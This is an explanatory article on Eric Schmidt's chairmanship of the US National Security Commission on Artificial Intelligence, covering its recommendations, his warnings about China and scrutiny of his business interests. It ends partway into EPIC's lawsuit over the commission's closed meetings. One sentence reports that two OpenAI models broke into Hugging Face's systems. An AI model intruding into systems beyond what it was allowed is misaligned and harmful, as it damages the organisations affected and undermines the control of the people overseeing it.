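# Eric Schmidt as Chair of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

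## What the commission was and how it turned advice into law

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised Congress and the President on AI and national security from 2018 to 2021. It had 15 members and a staff of about 20, and its recommendations were not binding. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commissioners published a short initial report, an interim report, quarterly memos and a 756-page final report. Congress wrote some of their proposals into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law.

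Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, its executive chairman until 2015, and executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, gives these dates in its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), which opened a lawsuit over the commission's closed meetings. He stayed on as a technical adviser to Alphabet until 2020. From 2016 to 2020 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory board of technologists and executives, so for a good part of his time at the commission he led two government panels at once.

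### The founding law and the fifteen members

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics, which runs a science policy news service, named Elise Stefanik, a House Republican from New York, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. The act told the commissioners to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for the country's security and defense. It listed ten topics for them to consider, including American competitiveness, foreign investment, recruitment of talent, the laws of war, ethics and data standards.

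Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto had introduced an earlier bill that May, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). Its list of topics also included economic security, workers displaced by AI, police use of the technology and ways to protect privacy, none of which section 1051 names. The commissioners did later write about privacy and civil liberties, but the brief Congress gave them was mostly about keeping an advantage.

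Cabinet secretaries filled three of the 15 seats. The chairs of six congressional committees, and each committee's senior member from the other party, filled the other twelve, one each. The names below combine NSCAI's published list with reporting by Inside Defense, a trade news service.

| Commissioner | Background | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former Google chief executive | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
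| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former telecoms regulator | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
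| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Bill Nelson (D), Senate Commerce |
| José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft Research | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist, founder of In-Q-Tel | Wilbur Ross, Secretary of Commerce |
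| William Mark | SRI International | James Mattis, Secretary of Defense |
| Jason Matheny | Former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Former Pentagon acquisition chief | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Google Cloud AI | James Mattis, Secretary of Defense |

Appointments were due by 13 November 2018. Pallone named Timothy Robinson that day, expressly to preserve his right to appoint someone else later. Warner first chose a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but switched to Darby after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve.

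Schmidt was appointed to the commission on the same date in 2018. The Congressional Record's *Appointment of Individual to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records that Thornberry appointed him as "a member" and does not mention the chair. Schmidt became chair two months later, in 2019. *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI* (Doubleday, 2019) reported the selection of Schmidt and Work on 18 January 2019, citing a statement the commission released through a Pentagon spokeswoman.

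The commissioners very likely elected their chair themselves. The Senate bill called for the members to elect a chair and vice chair from among themselves, and the enacted section follows that bill's paragraph numbering on either side of the clause. Any vote took place before the first plenary meeting, which was held on 11 March 2019.

Congress at first gave the commission until 1 October 2020. Section 1735 of the next year's NDAA added a year and moved the final report's due date to March 2021.

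### What the chair and vice chair could and could not do

Judge Trevor McFadden had to determine the commission's powers because EPIC's lawsuit depended partly on them. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), he found no sign of subpoena or contempt authority, and no authority to make final and binding decisions. The statute required the commissioners only to carry out a review and report on it. McFadden contrasted them with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members can compel testimony and require agencies to hand over documents. The commission's funding was also modest, as the founding act allowed it up to $10 million from the Pentagon's budget.

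Schmidt and Work therefore could not give orders to anyone outside the commission, but they could get people to talk to them. By September 2019 the commission had received more than 100 briefings, some classified, from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the White House. They also spoke for the commission in public. They signed the message that opens the interim report, invited outside papers through the national security publication *War on the Rocks*, and testified before Congress.

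The appointment process had given them another advantage. The House and Senate Armed Services committees draft the NDAA. Thornberry, who picked Schmidt, chaired the House committee at the time, and Reed, who picked Work, was the senior Democrat on the Senate committee. The NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which carried the first large batch of the commission's proposals, was named after Thornberry.

### From working group to statute

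Executive director Ylli Bajraktari ran a staff of direct hires and people on loan from the military services and civilian agencies. At the March 2019 meeting, the commissioners set up four working groups to cover research, the government's use of AI, the workforce, and global competitiveness and alliances. According to EPIC, which drew on the commission's report to Congress, each group met monthly and the full commission met every other month.

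The draft minutes in NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2020) illustrate the routine. On the afternoon of 28 June 2019, the research group spent four hours at the Pentagon reviewing how much the government was investing in AI research and through what policies and processes. Moore chaired, Schmidt and Horvitz attended, and the staff left with follow-up tasks. Proposals from such sessions went to the full commission for a vote.

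At first little came of this. The law called for an initial report by 9 February 2019, a month before the commissioners first met. They delivered a four-page report on 31 July that made no recommendations. Work explained in C4ISRNET's *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019) that the technology was moving so fast that early recommendations might need changing. The interim report of November 2019 set out the commissioners' first shared judgments on the state of American AI.

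In 2020 the commission switched to sending Congress a memo every quarter, in coordination with the two Armed Services committees. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that AI was moving too fast for the usual commission, which works on its own for a year before reporting. By that September, the commission had made over 80 recommendations.

The commission wrote its memos in a form that lawmakers could use. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included a funding table and an appendix of legislative language, so a member of Congress who liked an idea did not have to draft it from scratch. James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, and Stefanik, its senior Republican, championed a package drawn from the first memo while Congress was still working on the fiscal 2021 act. The act became law on 1 January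 2021, so the commission would have missed it by holding all its recommendations until March.

Lawmakers changed some of the commission's proposals. The commissioners wanted a senior steering committee on emerging technology that would bring the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together. The House bill included the committee but left out the intelligence agencies, and Schmidt and colleagues used their September testimony to argue for putting them back. The bill followed the commission more closely on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's hub for military AI. Its director would report straight to the Secretary of Defense or the deputy, as the commissioners had asked.

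### The National AI Research Resource

The proposal for a National AI Research Resource shows both how well this process worked and where it stalled. The March 2020 memo recommended the resource as a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers outside the big companies. The commissioners reasoned that much AI research needs expensive computation and large, carefully prepared datasets, and that companies hold most of both. They feared that the growing gap between "haves" in industry and "have nots" in universities would damage research and teaching. A public resource could also open up the government's own data for training AI systems.

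By September, section 5107 of the House version of the NDAA proposed a task force to plan the resource, without committing to build it. The commissioners called this a strong step in the right direction, and it became law. The statute, as reproduced on govinfo, required the director of the National Science Foundation to work with the White House science office to set up a task force of 12 members. They had to investigate whether the resource was feasible and advisable, then propose a roadmap for establishing and sustaining it. Getting from memo to law took about nine months, which is very quick for Congress.

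The rest went more slowly. The task force delivered its roadmap in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later. A permanent version needs another act of Congress. In June 2026, more than six years after the memo, the House Science Committee passed the CREATE AI Act, which would make the resource permanent, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of a much larger AI bill from the same year, also has a section on the resource.

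### The final report

The commissioners published their final report in March 2021. It has 16 chapters in two parts, the first on defense and the second on economic and technological competition. Each chapter has a matching "blueprint" of concrete steps. The commissioners again supplied draft bills, and this time added draft executive orders.

The largest requests were for money. In their opening letter, Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and development, which they called a modest down payment. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) proposed doubling the non-defense part of this funding every year until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026. That schedule implies $2 billion in 2022 and $16 billion in 2025, so later Congresses would have to approve nearly all of the growth.

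The commissioners also wanted to reorganize the government. A White House Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the Vice President, would write and oversee a national technology strategy. A National Technology Foundation would fund research, and a Digital Service Academy would train technologists for public service. In semiconductors, the commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China and pay to keep more than one source of cutting-edge chip manufacturing at home.

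The commissioners rejected a worldwide ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest. They held that such weapons can be lawful if their makers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. They made an exception for nuclear weapons, where they wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize a launch and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

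The commission stayed open for another six months to help implement the recommendations in its final report. Bajraktari said in Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* that the commissioners would focus on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA. The commission closed on 1 October 2021.

### How much became law

Two counts of the commission's proposals in the fiscal 2021 act differ. In the hearing transcript published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Langevin counted 13 provisions, most of them about the AI workforce. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, gave a figure of 19 recommendations in *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. They could both be right, because Langevin counted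 clauses that came from the first quarterly memo, while Rigler counted recommendations without that limit. But both had a stake in the result, since Langevin sponsored the package and Rigler had spoken for the commission, and neither explained how to count a partly adopted idea like the steering committee or the research resource.

By the higher count, 19 of the commission's more than 80 recommendations became law, a little under a quarter. That share somewhat understates the commission's effect, since many recommendations went to agencies that could act without a new law. Rigler, for instance, credited the commission with prompting the State Department to form a cyberspace bureau.

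Neither count covers the final report, which came out after the act had passed. Langevin said the report made over 100 recommendations, more than 50 of them within the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction. The boldest made the slowest progress, and when the commission closed, the United States had no Technology Competitiveness Council, National Technology Foundation or Digital Service Academy. Congress had been much more willing to order a plan, change a reporting line or set up a training program than to create a new institution or commit tens of billions of dollars.

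## The case that the United States could lose to China

The commission asked for tens of billions of dollars because its members thought China could overtake the United States in AI. Schmidt argued this in four pieces of testimony and a newspaper op-ed between January 2020 and March 2021, sometimes for the commission and sometimes for himself. Pieced together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI underlies both economic and military power.
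2. China is close behind the United States and has a state plan to take the lead.
3. Countries that lead early in a technology tend to keep their lead.
4. American companies cannot match the resources of the Chinese state on their own.
5. So Washington has to fund AI research and steer national technology strategy.

The fullest version of this case is in *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (Schmidt, 2021), written testimony for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Schmidt called the private sector America's great strength but did not expect large technology firms to compete with China's resources or to make the nationwide investments the country needed. He wanted a "hybrid approach" that aligned government and companies more closely. For semiconductors, he called for a 40 percent tax credit for building chip plants and another $12 billion for research and infrastructure over five years.

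Schmidt thought the government had been pulling back from research funding when it should have been investing. He told the House Science Committee that federal research spending fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.61 percent in 2017 (*Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, 2020).

The weakest step is the one about early leaders. Schmidt supported it with the example of telecommunications, where a network becomes more useful as more people join it, so one supplier can end up with most of the market. AI may not work that way. At the same Senate hearing, he warned that China would immediately adopt anything that open-source AI developers invented, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022). If a rival can copy an invention that quickly, inventing it first is less of an advantage. A defender could answer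 that the lasting advantages are in chips, technical standards and customers, which are much harder to copy than ideas.

### From "too simplistic" to "national crisis"

| Date | Setting | Capacity | How Schmidt described China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2020 | House Science Committee | Private citizen | On course to pass the US in AI in five to ten years |
| 27 February 2020 | *New York Times* op-ed | Own name, with both chairmanships in the byline | Same forecast, with the US "not playing to win" |
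| 17 September 2020 | House Armed Services subcommittee | For the commission, with three colleagues | A "pacing competitor" |
| 23 February 2021 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Personal capacity | Chinese leadership would be a "national crisis" |
| 12 March 2021 | Two House subcommittees | For the commission, with three colleagues | Able to pass the US within a decade |

In January 2020 Schmidt was worried about competition with China, but he told the House Science Committee that it was not "zero sum" and that "speaking of an arms race is too simplistic." He said many breakthroughs in one country would help researchers in the other. He wanted the two countries to work together on climate, disaster relief and health care, and to discuss AI safety. He opposed simple decoupling (cutting the trade, research and investment links between them) because he thought it would significantly harm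 the United States. But he wanted to change parts of the relationship, citing Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property.

Schmidt also feared that other governments would copy what he called "high-tech authoritarianism." Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries.

The op-ed appeared four weeks later as *I Used to Run Google. Silicon Valley Could Lose to China* (Schmidt, 2020). A group representing American manufacturers and other domestic producers reposted it as *Silicon Valley Needs the Federal Government*. Schmidt reused several of his January figures and argued that Americans, including Silicon Valley's leaders, had put too much faith in the private sector. He again called for working with China, adding space exploration and pandemics as areas for cooperation. He left out decoupling and the warning about arms-race talk.

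News outlets simplified his position further. Bloomberg Law's *Former Google CEO Says China Will Surpass U.S. in AI* (2020) reported his range of five to ten years, but under a headline that mentioned only five. The Next Web's *Eric Schmidt says big tech needs government help to keep up* (2020) described the op-ed as a plea to stay ahead in "the AI arms race," a phrase he had rejected a month earlier.

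In September 2020, Schmidt and colleagues told a House subcommittee that China had the strategy, resources and determination to use AI against American interests. They supported "calibrated and tailored" protection of American technology, but warned that the government should not treat basic research or private business mainly as a security problem.

In February 2021 Schmidt told the Senate that he had never been more worried that a rival would soon displace the United States, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Eric Schmidt Warns Congress* (2021). He said China was trying to match or beat American work in semiconductors, AI, energy, quantum computing, communications and synthetic biology.

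His two roles were also hardest to tell apart at this hearing. His written statement gave his personal views, but it also previewed the commission's final report, due six days later. When Senator Joni Ernst asked how American military AI compared with China's plans, Schmidt answered that "we believe" the American lead was one or two years, rather than five or ten. Ernst repeated the figure and said the country must not lose that edge. The estimate entered the Senate record sounding like a commission finding. The following Monday, Schmidt clarified that it was his own and not necessarily the commission's, the Times Free Press reported.

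In the commission's own statement on 12 March, Schmidt and his colleagues told the House that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They wanted the United States and its allies to coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. But they acknowledged that deep academic and commercial ties with China complicated any response, and asked Congress to protect American technology "without unduly hindering innovation."

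The phrases "arms race" and "national crisis" are compatible, since the first describes a relationship and the second describes how urgent a problem is. Schmidt supported some cooperation with China throughout this period, but he gave it less space, going from a full paragraph with examples in January 2020 to half a sentence about "areas of mutual interest" in February 2021. His language became more urgent, but his forecast barely changed. In January 2020 he thought China would overtake the United States in five to ten years, and in 2021 he thought it could do so within the next decade.

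### What the indicators measured

Schmidt backed his January 2020 forecast with a handful of figures. None of them directly compared the quality of the two countries' AI systems.

Schmidt said China had almost twice as many supercomputers as the United States. That count ignores the machines' speed, and many supercomputers simulate weather or physics rather than train AI. He also said China had about 15 times as many 5G base stations, the radio equipment that connects phones to a network. That figure reflects how fast phone companies were building, which matters more for using AI widely than for inventing it. China also has over four times as many people, so its lead in base stations per person was closer to three or four to one.

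The figure on research papers was a forecast by Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who expected Chinese researchers to overtake Americans by 2025 in the most-cited one percent of AI papers. Citations are a reasonable measure of influence among researchers, but a much poorer measure of who can build and sell a working system. National totals are also unclear because some papers have both American and Chinese authors. Schmidt told the committee that the number of these papers had doubled in a decade.

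The Global AI Index was the broadest evidence. Tortoise Media, a British news company, combined 150 indicators into one score per country, so the result depended on each indicator's weight. The United States scored almost twice as high as China and was the "undisputed leader." The prediction that China would overtake the United States came from projecting trends. Starting from half the American score, China's would have to grow about 7 percent a year faster to draw level in ten years, or about 15 percent faster to draw level in five. Schmidt added that his own contact with Chinese technologists made the projection seem "about right." His experience gives that judgment some weight, but nobody else can check it.

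Schmidt expected China to spend more than the United States on research by 2030 and to have the larger economy some time after that. Those trends are relevant to whether private companies could match a determined state, but they would not show that China was close behind in AI.

### How the forecasts have held up

The five-to-ten-year range in Schmidt's January 2020 testimony runs from January 2025 to January 2030. In late 2026, American companies still have the strongest public models, and the best open Chinese models are some months behind. By this measure at least, China missed the early end of the range, but the forecast could still prove correct. The commission's March 2021 version runs until 2031.

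Schmidt's forecast also assumed that current trends would continue, but Washington then tried to change them, notably by limiting China's access to AI chips. This makes the forecast very hard to refute, because if China does not overtake the United States, Schmidt can say that Washington acted in time.

The estimate of "one or two years" is even harder to check, because Schmidt did not tell Ernst what the United States was ahead in. People now usually measure the gap by how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score on a test. The result depends on the test and on release dates, since companies can hold back their strongest models. The chatbots compared today hardly existed in February 2021. Taken at face value, Schmidt's estimates describe an American lead that shrank from a year or two to about six months in under six years, which supports his view that China was close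 behind more than the idea that an early lead tends to last.

### Whether "race" is the right word

Some critics argue that such alarm is itself dangerous. A week after the op-ed, a columnist in the South China Morning Post observed that Silicon Valley had suddenly discovered the "Thucydides trap," the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the tendency of a rising power and an established one to end up at war. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta partly on Athens' growth and partly on the alarm it caused in Sparta. On this view, overstating a threat can help bring it about. Analysts went further in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), warning that the two countries' race for AI supremacy could drive humanity "off a cliff."

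Schmidt's own evidence can also support the case that he inflated the threat. His broadest study put the United States far ahead, and the more frightening numbers were about phone masts and the size of economies.

Other critics think "race" misdescribes what China is doing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* compares the two countries' strategies. If Chinese companies care more about making models cheap and getting them into use, a gap in months at the frontier does not measure how well they are meeting their main goals.

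A decent reply to both groups is that China itself had announced that it wanted to lead the world in all aspects of AI by 2030, as Schmidt told Ernst. China had also advanced much faster than people expected. As late as 2015, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, American industry leaders put Chinese companies in the third tier, alongside German and French ones. The following year, a system from the AI company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which the paper calls China's "Sputnik moment."

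China could also gain a great deal from cheap, widely used models without ever having the best one. Schmidt's worry would then still apply, but it would be about which models people around the world adopt, and more federal research money might do little to change that. The critics' case against the word "race" is stronger than their case against the underlying concern.

### Schmidt's estimates in 2025 and 2026

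Schmidt's public view of who was ahead changed after the commission closed. In October 2023, he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was leading. At the same forum on 18 November 2024, with Allison moderating, he said the country was falling behind (Mao and Patel, *Harvard Crimson*, 2024).

In April 2025 Schmidt spoke of AI as a race without his earlier qualification, telling a House committee "We need to get there first" when discussing AI more intelligent than humans (Broadband Breakfast, *Schmidt Warns Congress*, 2025). Yet a month earlier he and two co-authors had warned that a "Manhattan Project" approach to such AI could backfire (Nolan, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, 2025).

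Schmidt first used the figure of six months in a hypothetical. At an AI expo in Washington in June 2025, he described a fast-moving competitor about six months behind the United States, Fortune (2025) reported. In a video that spread in China a year later, he gave the figure as an actual estimate. He said he had thought a year earlier that China was one to two years behind, but the latest analysis put the gap at under six months.

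The date of that video is uncertain. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, places the talk in May 2026 at the second AI expo of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank Schmidt founded after the commission. But the second expo may have been the 2025 one, which would make the estimate a year older. The Ukrainian outlet ZN.UA also reported in mid-2026, in *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, that he put China half a year behind, but its report may be based on the same talk.

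In the video Schmidt also said that he and others in government had worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China. He said the policy had seemed to work but was starting to fail, because Chinese developers had built top models on weaker hardware. He liked having a real competitor but disliked China's focus on open models, which anyone can download and run, because no one, including the United States, would control them.

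Western companies have already used such models. Sebastian Mallaby gave an example in July 2026 on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. After two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model to work out what had happened.

Schmidt's most conciliatory remarks are also his least well sourced. According to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026), he told the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco on 22 October 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed to about six months. He credited China with cheaper models and faster deployment, and predicted that most countries would use Chinese models. He also said the contest was not zero-sum and China was not America's enemy. China Daily is state-run, its item is a short summary of a video, and the remarks lack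 confirmation from outside Chinese state media.

The six-month figure is consistent with earlier reports in other outlets, and Schmidt had used "zero sum" in the same way in January 2020. The line about China not being an enemy deserves more caution, because a Chinese state newspaper had an obvious reason to feature it. If the report is accurate, the prediction about Chinese models departs further from his earlier views. In February 2021 he told the Senate that America needed global platforms of its own, because being forced to use Chinese ones would be "a disaster."

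## Business interests and closed meetings

While Schmidt urged the federal government to spend more on AI, he owned stakes in companies that build and sell it. Ethics law allowed this within limits because he chaired the commission as a special government employee. Such officials work for the government for no more than 130 days a year and may keep outside jobs and investments.

Two advocacy groups uncovered much of what the public knows about the overlap between Schmidt's business interests and his role on the commission. EPIC campaigns for privacy and open government, and the Tech Transparency Project investigates large technology companies. Both groups are critics of Schmidt, but the government records and tax filings they obtained are useful even to readers who disagree with their conclusions.

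### What the ethics rules required

Special government employees are among the officials who must file confidential financial reports, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). A confidential report lists a person's assets, sources of income, debts and outside positions. Filers submit it to their own agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports*. The public cannot see it, and filers are not asked for the value of each asset, so the agency does not learn it either, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure*.

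*Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC (Winters, 2022), says the commission withheld Schmidt's entire form from the group, which suggests that it was a confidential report. EPIC (2021) reported that the form was 38 pages long and that such forms usually have a dozen pages at most. The journalist Jonathan Guyer wrote in The American Prospect in January 2021 that most commissioners' forms were 7 to 11 pages. Schmidt therefore had far more interests to list than his colleagues did, but the page count does not show how much they were worth or whether they conflicted with his work.

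Officials must also sometimes recuse themselves from decisions. A criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, bars them from taking part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of a spouse, or of an organization where the official is a director or trustee, in the same way.

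A contract is a particular matter, and a rule aimed at one industry can be, but broad policy that affects many different groups is not. Schmidt would have had to step aside from advice on whether Google should win a contract, but probably not from a proposal to double federal spending on AI research. Most of the commission's proposals were similarly broad, so its chair could gain a good deal from them without breaking the law.

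### Google and Alphabet

When Schmidt became chair in January 2019, he was on Alphabet's board and also advised the company on technology. He was one of three men who controlled its Class B shares, which carry ten times the votes of regular shares, according to Bloomberg's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Stepping Down From Alphabet Board*. He left the board in June 2019, which Guyer describes as leaving Alphabet, but he remained an adviser until February 2020, according to CBS News' *Eric Schmidt, Who Led Google to Dominance, Has Left Company*. His roles as commission chair and Alphabet adviser therefore overlapped for about 13 months.

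Schmidt's job as an adviser paid $1 a year, but he still held about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock in 2020, so a one percent rise in the price was worth $53 million to him. In a 2022 securities filing, after the commission had closed, he named himself, a family trust and two family foundations as holders of Alphabet stock.

Schmidt's tie to Alphabet was public. A fact sheet in the records that NSCAI (2020) released to EPIC lists him as "Technical Advisor to Alphabet." In November 2019, he moderated the commission's first public event, sitting with a top Google official and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of the Pentagon's AI center. He joked to the audience, "I work with and for both of them."

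He then asked the two men to explain the successes of Project Maven, a $17 million Pentagon contract under which Google used AI to examine drone footage. A dozen Google employees had resigned over it. Guyer thought Schmidt was effectively using a government event to market Google's services. Schmidt has said he played no part in winning the contract.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all sold to the government, and each had a senior employee on the commission. When the commission started work, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Inside Defense reported that another commissioner, the venture capitalist Gilman Louie, sat on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin.

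Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, rejected the idea that the commission was free of conflicts of interest. She told Hendrix, in *AI and National Security*, that its members were "basically current and former CEOs and other senior managers of big tech companies." That is an overstatement, since the description fits five of the 15 members. The others included a university president, a NASA laboratory scientist and several former officials. But the five still made up a third of the commission and included Schmidt, its chair.

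Robert Work, the vice chair, told Guyer that members watched for potential conflicts of interest at their meetings and kept the conversation away from "particular commercial interests." The law makes a similar distinction, but his statement does not address whether Schmidt ever recused himself. Guyer also noted that the commission used Google's products for email and documents. A spokesperson replied that the staff had chosen Google's federally approved software without Schmidt's input.

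After the Maven protests, Google pledged in June 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, and it kept that pledge until 2025. When the commissioners rejected a ban on AI-enabled weapons in 2021, they were defending a market that Google had promised to stay out of, so it is hard to argue that Schmidt was seeking weapons work for his old company. But Google could still sell the Pentagon cloud computing and other kinds of AI, and the commission wanted the government to buy more of both. Winters and Guyer both show that Schmidt had an incentive to favor Google, but neither identifies a contract or recommendation that he steered toward the company.

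### Rebellion Defense and other investments

Schmidt expected new companies to take on the military work that many Google engineers disliked. He guessed that founders would start firms "more in alignment with the mission and values of the military." One of these was Rebellion Defense, which launched in the summer of 2019 to make AI software for the defense industry. By Guyer's account, Schmidt's venture capital firm invested in it about a month after he left Alphabet's board. Schmidt also joined Rebellion's board. He had been chair of the commission for about six months by then.

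Rebellion raised $63 million that year from several investors, but Guyer does not give Schmidt's share. The company's website showed Schmidt's photograph with a link to his profile on the Defense Innovation Board, which he also chaired, but no biography. In November 2020 Rebellion won an Air Force contract to build a data-sharing network.

Schmidt's investment in Rebellion was a more serious conflict than his Alphabet shares, because he made it while advising the government to use more of what Rebellion sold. He had owned the Alphabet shares for well over a decade before he became chair. Still, the commission did not award contracts, and Guyer offers no evidence that Schmidt helped Rebellion win one. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Guyer that Schmidt's role "seemed like an obvious conflict of interest" and that Schmidt had "many, many financial incentives" to want federal agencies to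 adopt AI aggressively.

Guyer counted more than half a dozen national security startups in which Schmidt had invested. Winters lists further interests, but as they stood in April 2022, six months after the commission closed, and mostly without dates. The dates matter:

- **Civis Analytics**, a data company, had Schmidt's backing from its founding in 2013.
- **D. E. Shaw** is a hedge fund in which Schmidt's family office bought a 20 percent stake in 2015 from the bankrupt bank Lehman Brothers.
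- **Abacus.AI** is on the list with no date for his investment.
- **SandboxAQ**, an AI and quantum technology company, did not split off from Alphabet until March 2022, so his separate stake in it came too late to affect his work as chair.

A stake that Schmidt bought before 2019 could still create a conflict of interest if he held it while he was chair. But D. E. Shaw trades many kinds of assets, and a general push for military AI would affect the firm much less directly than it would affect Rebellion.

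### The Hillhouse investment and the Beijing trip

Schmidt also had money in China while he was warning Congress about the country. In 2019, a foundation that he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder Ltd, according to tax filings cited in the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry While Warning U.S* (2024). A feeder fund passes investors' money to a larger master fund. Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, ran the master fund.

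In 2016 Hillhouse joined the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences in launching a $150 million AI fund. It also led a $55 million investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition technology China's Ministry of Public Security uses. However, the Tech Transparency Project lists Yitu among Hillhouse's other investments and does not trace the foundation's money to it. The master fund's holdings did include Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies.

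Schmidt's commission later cited Hillhouse in its final report as an example of the challenge the United States faced, calling it a "$60 billion behemoth." His foundation still had more than $16 million in the feeder fund, according to the latest tax filing available in 2024.

But the investment is a weak explanation for his advice. The sum was about a third of one percent of the value of his Alphabet stock, and it belonged to his foundation. Schmidt's commission also wanted tighter controls on the chipmaking equipment that Chinese companies could buy, which could have hurt a fund full of Chinese technology companies. The evidence does support a charge of inconsistency, because Schmidt was telling Americans that China's AI industry was a danger while his foundation was helping to finance it.

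The Beijing emails raise a more specific ethics question. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private philanthropic venture, wrote to the commission's research director at a government address. The employee asked about AI meetings Schmidt might hold "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China that November, and copied Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director. The research director replied "happy to help out" the same day.

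The Schmidt Futures employee then handed out tasks, including writing a "one pager on interesting companies in Beijing" and following up with past government contacts. The Tech Transparency Project obtained these emails through a FOIA request, but the government had blacked out the names of the people who got the tasks.

Federal rules bar special government employees from asking subordinates to spend official time on anything but official duties, and from using public office for private gain. Schmidt's own employee called the meetings personal, which makes the exchange look bad. But the emails do not show whether government staff did the work, what they recommended, or whether Schmidt knew about the request. He could also argue that meeting Chinese AI investors was useful preparation for running a commission on AI competition, although the words "in a personal capacity" make that argument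 harder.

Schmidt flew to China on 19 November, two weeks after the commission published its interim report, and returned on 24 November. He had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who had become an AI investor. He also appeared at a discussion with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. A House committee later investigated Shen's firm over its investments in Chinese companies.

Schmidt also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a Chinese university's summary, he told her that the United States should treat China "as a competitor", not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. The Tech Transparency Project calls this a "two-track approach", with warnings in Washington and friendship in Beijing. But Schmidt also called for some cooperation with China when he testified to Congress two months later, so his messages in the two capitals were not far apart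 on this point.

### EPIC's lawsuit

For its first year, the commission held all its working meetings in private. EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission itself that September. It got no records from either and sued on 27 September. By then the commissioners had held at least 13 meetings without publishing a notice, an agenda or minutes for any of them.

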